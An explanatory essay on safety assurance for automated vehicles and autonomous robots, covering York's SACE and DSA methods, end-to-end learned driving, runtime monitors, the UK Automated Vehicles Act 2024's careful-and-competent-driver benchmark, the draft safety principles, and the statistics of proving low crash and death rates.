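At 70 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 36 metres behind a car that brakes at 8. If worn tyres reduce its braking rate to 5, it needs about 52 metres. Hawkins and colleagues rightly require engineers to validate such assumptions and record them in the safety case.

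SACE takes its definition of "safe enough" from outside, and in Britain the legal standard of a careful and competent driver would supply at least part of it. The third stage can't be finished until somebody has settled that definition.

Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern verification. In version 1, from July 2022, a single log contained the planned tests, the reasons for them and the evidence that they were good enough. Version 1.1 separates the plan from the log, which now records what the testers did, who did it, when, and what went wrong. The engineers must also explain how their different tests together provide adequate evidence, and argue that they carried out the testing or proof in a trustworthy way. These changes are sensible because a plan can look thorough even if nobody followed it.

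Alexander became an author with version 1.1. In 2022, the other six said that they would validate SACE on case studies "in the coming months" and add the details to the document. Four years later, the document still doesn't include the case studies. The introduction still refers to planned ones, but the afterword no longer includes the promise.

### A robot in a sealed box

However, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) applied SACE elsewhere, in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, to a robotic glovebox with AI, intended to help prepare and process nuclear material. A glovebox is a sealed enclosure that normally has built-in gloves, so that people can handle dangerous material from outside. The team used SACE to build confidence in the initial design, then offered the safety case to a regulatory sandbox run by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), where regulators and developers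 can explore a new technology together.

This shows that engineers can use SACE on a real industrial design. It isn't an independent test, because Osborne and Hawkins are two of the paper's six authors (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024). A safety case for an initial design also doesn't show how the finished machine will behave. In *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, King and Nair (2025) discuss SACE in connection with the assurance case for a defence project, so interest in it extends beyond the nuclear industry.

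*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) reports that existing ways of analysing hazards still work when a robot is autonomous, but that there is a gap when the autonomy is itself part of what keeps people safe. This gap matters for cars because pedestrians depend on their decisions, whereas a sealed box can protect people even if the robot inside it makes a poor choice. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in the nuclear industry as an open problem.

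### When nobody wrote the decision

DSA is easiest to picture in a vehicle with separate software for detecting objects and for choosing how to respond to them. Some developers instead train a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, which is called end-to-end driving. Such a network may have no identifiable step that corresponds to a decision to turn right, and no list of options that an engineer could read. ONR describes a similar problem with AI in general, where hazard analysis is very difficult because developers often don't specify the behaviour they expect and the decision process is opaque.

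Much of the method still applies to end-to-end systems, because an analyst finds the decision points by studying the driving task, not the code. Any vehicle turning right has to go or wait, and it can only change its speed and direction, whether its developers wrote rules or trained a network. Hawkins and colleagues also exclude the system's belief from the hazardous scenario, because it is only a possible cause. "The car turns in front of an oncoming vehicle" is therefore a hazardous scenario for an end-to-end system too, and the requirement for a seven-second gap still applies. Osborne and colleagues don't make this argument about end-to-end driving, but it follows from how they set up the analysis.

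McDermid and colleagues explain how to connect such requirements to a learned component. They expect systems to use machine learning both to understand their surroundings and to make decisions. Engineers use one York process to look for errors in the system's picture of the world, and another, which includes DSA, to look for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. Both processes lead to requirements for the learned parts, and engineers then assure those parts with AMLAS, York's method for machine learning components. For the right turn, engineers would have to check that the training data included enough fast cars and partly hidden motorcycles, test the trained network on data it had not seen, and confirm that it behaved the same way on the car's own hardware.

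A team that included none of AMLAS's developers has used it on an automatic emergency braking system designed to protect pedestrians. This is encouraging, but emergency braking is a much narrower job than driving. Researchers at the University of York have also analysed a glovebox robot arm trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. They first asked how each learned function could fail, then did a HAZOP on the learning component and used the results to write safety requirements. So analysts can examine a learned system by starting from the job it is supposed to do, at least when that job is narrow.

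An end-to-end system makes the causes of a bad decision harder to find. If the car turns into the path of a motorcycle, the engineers may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the motorcycle or detected it and misjudged the gap. Better sensors might fix the first problem but not the second. The two York processes rely on that distinction, and so does the targeted HAZOP, which can be used only if the system has understanding points to examine.

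A learned system may also do something that the analysts didn't list, such as starting the turn, hesitating and creeping backwards. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using simulation to check the hazardous scenarios. Running the actual network through thousands of simulated right turns might also reveal options that the analysts missed.

They also recommend considering a runtime monitor, an independent component that checks the system's behaviour against set limits while it operates. A monitor could block a turn when the gap is too short, even if the network had chosen to turn. But it would need its own reliable estimate of the gap, and if it used the same camera, the van would hide the motorcycle from both. It would also need rules for when not to intervene, since stopping the car halfway across the lane could cause a crash. Hawkins and colleagues call defining the limits one of the biggest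 challenges of using monitors.

Analysts can therefore foresee many of the decisions a vehicle will have to make on a road, but they need evidence of how a learned system will make them. McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach doesn't specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. For a learned system, the amount could be very large. If a car completes 3,000 independent and realistic test turns without a dangerous one, its developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one turn in 1,000 is dangerous. A car that makes 20 such turns a day could still make a dangerous one about every 50 days. To show a rate below one in ten million in the same way, the developers would need about 30 million turns without a dangerous one. They would also have to start again whenever they retrained the network, unless they could show that the earlier results still applied.

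## Is matching a careful and competent human driver enough?

Somebody has to decide how safe the vehicle must be, however much evidence a developer collects. York's guidance leaves that decision to others. In Britain, Parliament partly made it in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark.

The Act followed a four-year review by two official law reform bodies. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), weighed three possible standards, listed here from the most demanding to the least:

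- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

The choice matters because the "average" covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, half asleep or disqualified, while competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents. Of the 89 people and organisations who responded on this question, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the careful one and five the fault-based standard. The other 38 wanted a variation or something else.

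Developers such as Five AI warned that too strict a safety standard would keep useful vehicles off the road, while the Commissions saw a problem with a lax one. When a drunk driver kills someone, society blames the driver and often sends them to prison. If the law required only average safety, a regulator might have to treat an equally bad crash by an automated vehicle as within the permitted tolerance. This is a good argument about what the public will accept, but it doesn't answer the developers' point that delay can also lead to deaths.

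The Commissions didn't choose between the standards. They considered the acceptable level of risk a political question and recommended that ministers publish a standard for measuring safety, including a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain. They expected the standard to be most useful once vehicles were on the road and there was data to compare.

### Ten draft principles

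The Act requires the Transport Secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles (SoSP) with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The Secretary must pay particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform.

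The government put a draft to consultation in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the Department said it would publish a response, so the final wording may differ. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
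4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and have a strategy for when they might exceed them
10. take account of the particular territory where they will operate.

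The draft doesn't cover the handover of control to a person, which the Department intends to deal with elsewhere in the regulations.

The Act would allow a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the Department proposes to set the standard at that level. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter one could delay deployment and put Britain out of step with a planned UN regulation. The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because the Department admits that its 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

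The draft relies on behaviours instead of a definition. The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will improve. One advantage is that an examiner can observe behaviour before a vehicle goes on sale. Two government agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles.

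Good driving behaviour is weaker evidence of safety for a machine than for a person. An examiner who watches a learner give way to pedestrians can assume that the learner would also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. An automated vehicle might give way to every pedestrian in the same test and still fail to recognise that child.

The Department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to produce enough data, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the test for authorisation, but they are less persuasive for later monitoring, which was the main use the Law Commissions had in mind for a measurable standard.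 The Department hasn't yet decided which measures it will use for monitoring.

### How good is a careful driver?

The government also commissioned research into public views of the benchmark. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research held six workshops with 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They heard from experts, discussed road casualties and worked through driving scenarios.

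The share of participants who called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Many still found the phrase vague, and one driver from Stirling complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means". Some rural drivers wanted vehicles to cross road markings when that was the safe thing to do, and feared that following the rules rigidly would provoke other drivers.

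The rise in support should be interpreted cautiously because the sample was small and not meant to represent the country, and participants had seen a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation may have led to more support than the phrase alone would have.

They also recommend criteria that make the benchmark equivalent to "only the standard of the very best drivers". The draft SoSP appears to set a lower standard. It says that human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules, a description that many people could meet at least some of the time. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much stricter test for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving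 examiner. Some of the support in the workshops may therefore have been for a higher standard than the government has proposed.

Of the 84 participants, 35 said the evidence of safety they would trust most was independent certification or audits. Real-world outcomes such as collision data came second with 16, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. It seems people can accept the benchmark and still want someone independent to check how the company claims to have met it.

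### What crash rates can show

The best case for comparing vehicles with human drivers comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The research found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark. There were 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Waymo has since published results covering more than twice the distance in the first study.

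British roads are safer than American ones, so the human benchmark would be harder to beat here, but these differences are large enough to leave a margin. Even if the American drivers had been four times as dangerous as British ones, a rate 85% below theirs would still be 40% below the British rate. That assumes Waymo's vehicles would drive as well in Britain, which can't be established from American data. The results also come from one company, as the Department points out, and are little evidence of how safe its competitors are.

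Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. Britain has recently had about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about five per billion miles. Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and that deaths occur independently. The probability of driving N miles without one is

e^(−rN).

This falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A developer therefore needs about 3/r miles without a death to be 95% confident that the rate is below r. For five deaths per billion miles, that is 600 million miles. A hundred cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 120 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the testing, the required distance would rise to about 950 million miles.

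This is a standard statistical calculation, not Osborne's, and it uses the same reasoning as for the 3,000 test turns in the previous section. If Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without any deaths, that would show only that their death rate was below about 53 per billion miles, a limit more than ten times the British average. The injury figures are more informative because injuries are more common.

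Even 600 million miles would show only that the fleet was no worse than average. If careful and competent drivers had half the average death rate, it would take twice that distance to show that the fleet matched them. The Law Commissions cite modelling by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that it would take 8.8 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the US average. Death rates therefore can't show whether a vehicle is safe enough before it is authorised.

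### Safer for whom?

A fleet could also reduce total harm and still be unacceptable. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a favourable overall crash rate doesn't excuse a vehicle that drives negligently, repeats a known dangerous fault, or shifts risk on to vulnerable people.

London's figures show how the last of these could happen. In 2019 there were 575 deaths and serious injuries among car occupants, and 3,147 among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If automated cars halved the first figure but raised the second by 5%, the total would fall by about 130, but about 157 more people outside cars would die or suffer serious injuries. Waymo's results for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that this isn't inevitable, but an overall average would hide it if it happened. The draft SoSP rules out a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any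 group, which might still allow a small one.

The right comparison also depends on the kind of vehicle. A driverless bus that was safer than the average car could still be more dangerous than the bus it replaced, because buses are much safer than vehicles as a whole. Insurers told the Law Commissions that automated cars should have to match people driving cars with the most advanced driver assistance.

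Another difficulty is that the cars in a fleet share software. A driver who never checks for motorcycles endangers people near one car, but software with the same weakness endangers people near every car in the fleet. Even then, the victims may be too few to change the fleet's overall crash rate noticeably.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case addresses that weakness because the developer has to show how the vehicle controls each hazard, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a van. A crash rate can show that a fleet has done well so far, but not whether the developer understands why.

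HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the government on low-speed automated vehicles, illustrates the difference. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into its path, the crash rate doesn't change, but HORIBA MIRA and its partners would still record a failure. They would also allow a vehicle to do well in a test that ended in an unavoidable collision, if it reduced the harm as effectively as a human driver probably would have.

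They recommend that developers argue for safety separately for each system and place, with no universal numerical threshold. A developer could compare its vehicle with a careful and competent driver, or show that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that many British industries use. These approaches can lead to different decisions. If a vehicle already matches a careful and competent driver, the comparison gives the developer no reason to add a cheap sensor that would prevent some of the remaining crashes, but the practicability test probably does.

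A weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them. *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses they received, includes a warning from the Faculty of Advocates against relying too much on manufacturers' claims, with the cladding on Grenfell Tower as a possible example. The Faculty also warns against relying on specific tests, citing makers of diesel cars who concentrated on test results at the expense of emissions on the road. Crash data from vehicles in service can expose a hazard that the safety case missed, so a regulator needs both the safety case and the crash data.

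Britain may well end up with both, because the planned UN regulation would require manufacturers to provide a structured safety case and monitor their vehicles in service, while also using the careful and competent driver as its general standard. In June 2026, the Department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted. The SoSP would then be one check among several, which makes its lack of detail about hazards less worrying.

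### York's part in the policy

York's research programme, the AAIP, responded to the Law Commissions' third consultation. According to the Law Commissions' analysis, it rejected "safer than the average driver" as a measure and favoured a blend of measures. It wanted manufacturers to use the safety case to justify how they handle risks, case by case.

The programme also argued that regulators should watch tests instead of running them, because regulators usually lack the resources and because testing a vehicle without understanding how it works would leave many problems undetected. It called for separate approval for each type of vehicle fitted with the same ADS, because brakes, steering and sensor positions all affect performance, and even paint can interfere with radar. This dependence on the vehicle is a useful objection to treating the software as a driver who can simply move from one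 car to another.

York was also a partner in the HORIBA MIRA report, with the transport consultancy TRL and the developer Five. In *Response to: Law Commission announcement about safety assurance scheme*, McDermid wrote that the programme had contributed to an earlier Law Commission consultation, and called for assurance methods that could keep up with software updates and systems that continue to learn. The statement is undated but seems to answer an announcement covered in TransportXtra's *Law Commission publishes analysis of responses to automated vehicle consultation* (2019).

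These contributions came from York or its programme, and they don't establish what Osborne himself did. The Law Commission's index of the 117 responses, *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3*, lists York's response under the programme's name alone. Osborne's papers have implications for the benchmark, but the ones that follow are inferences, and there is no record of him endorsing them.

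Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid argue that machines can create hazards that a person would avoid. If so, a list of what good drivers do is an incomplete guide to what could go wrong with an automated driver. The consultation offers some support for this, as respondents suggested that automated vehicles should be able to detect and respond to their own faults, a skill that a description of careful driving wouldn't normally include. The draft has no separate principle for this, although the ninth, on staying within limits, covers part of the problem.

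That ninth principle is also the closest to Osborne and Hawkins's work on the context of safe operation. Under the draft, developers should respect a vehicle's limits, but it doesn't explain how to find them. Osborne and Hawkins's method could help developers do so. A developer would still have to define "careful" in numbers. For the right turn across traffic, neither the Act nor the draft principles specify how large a gap a careful driver would wait for, so the developer would have to choose one and justify it.
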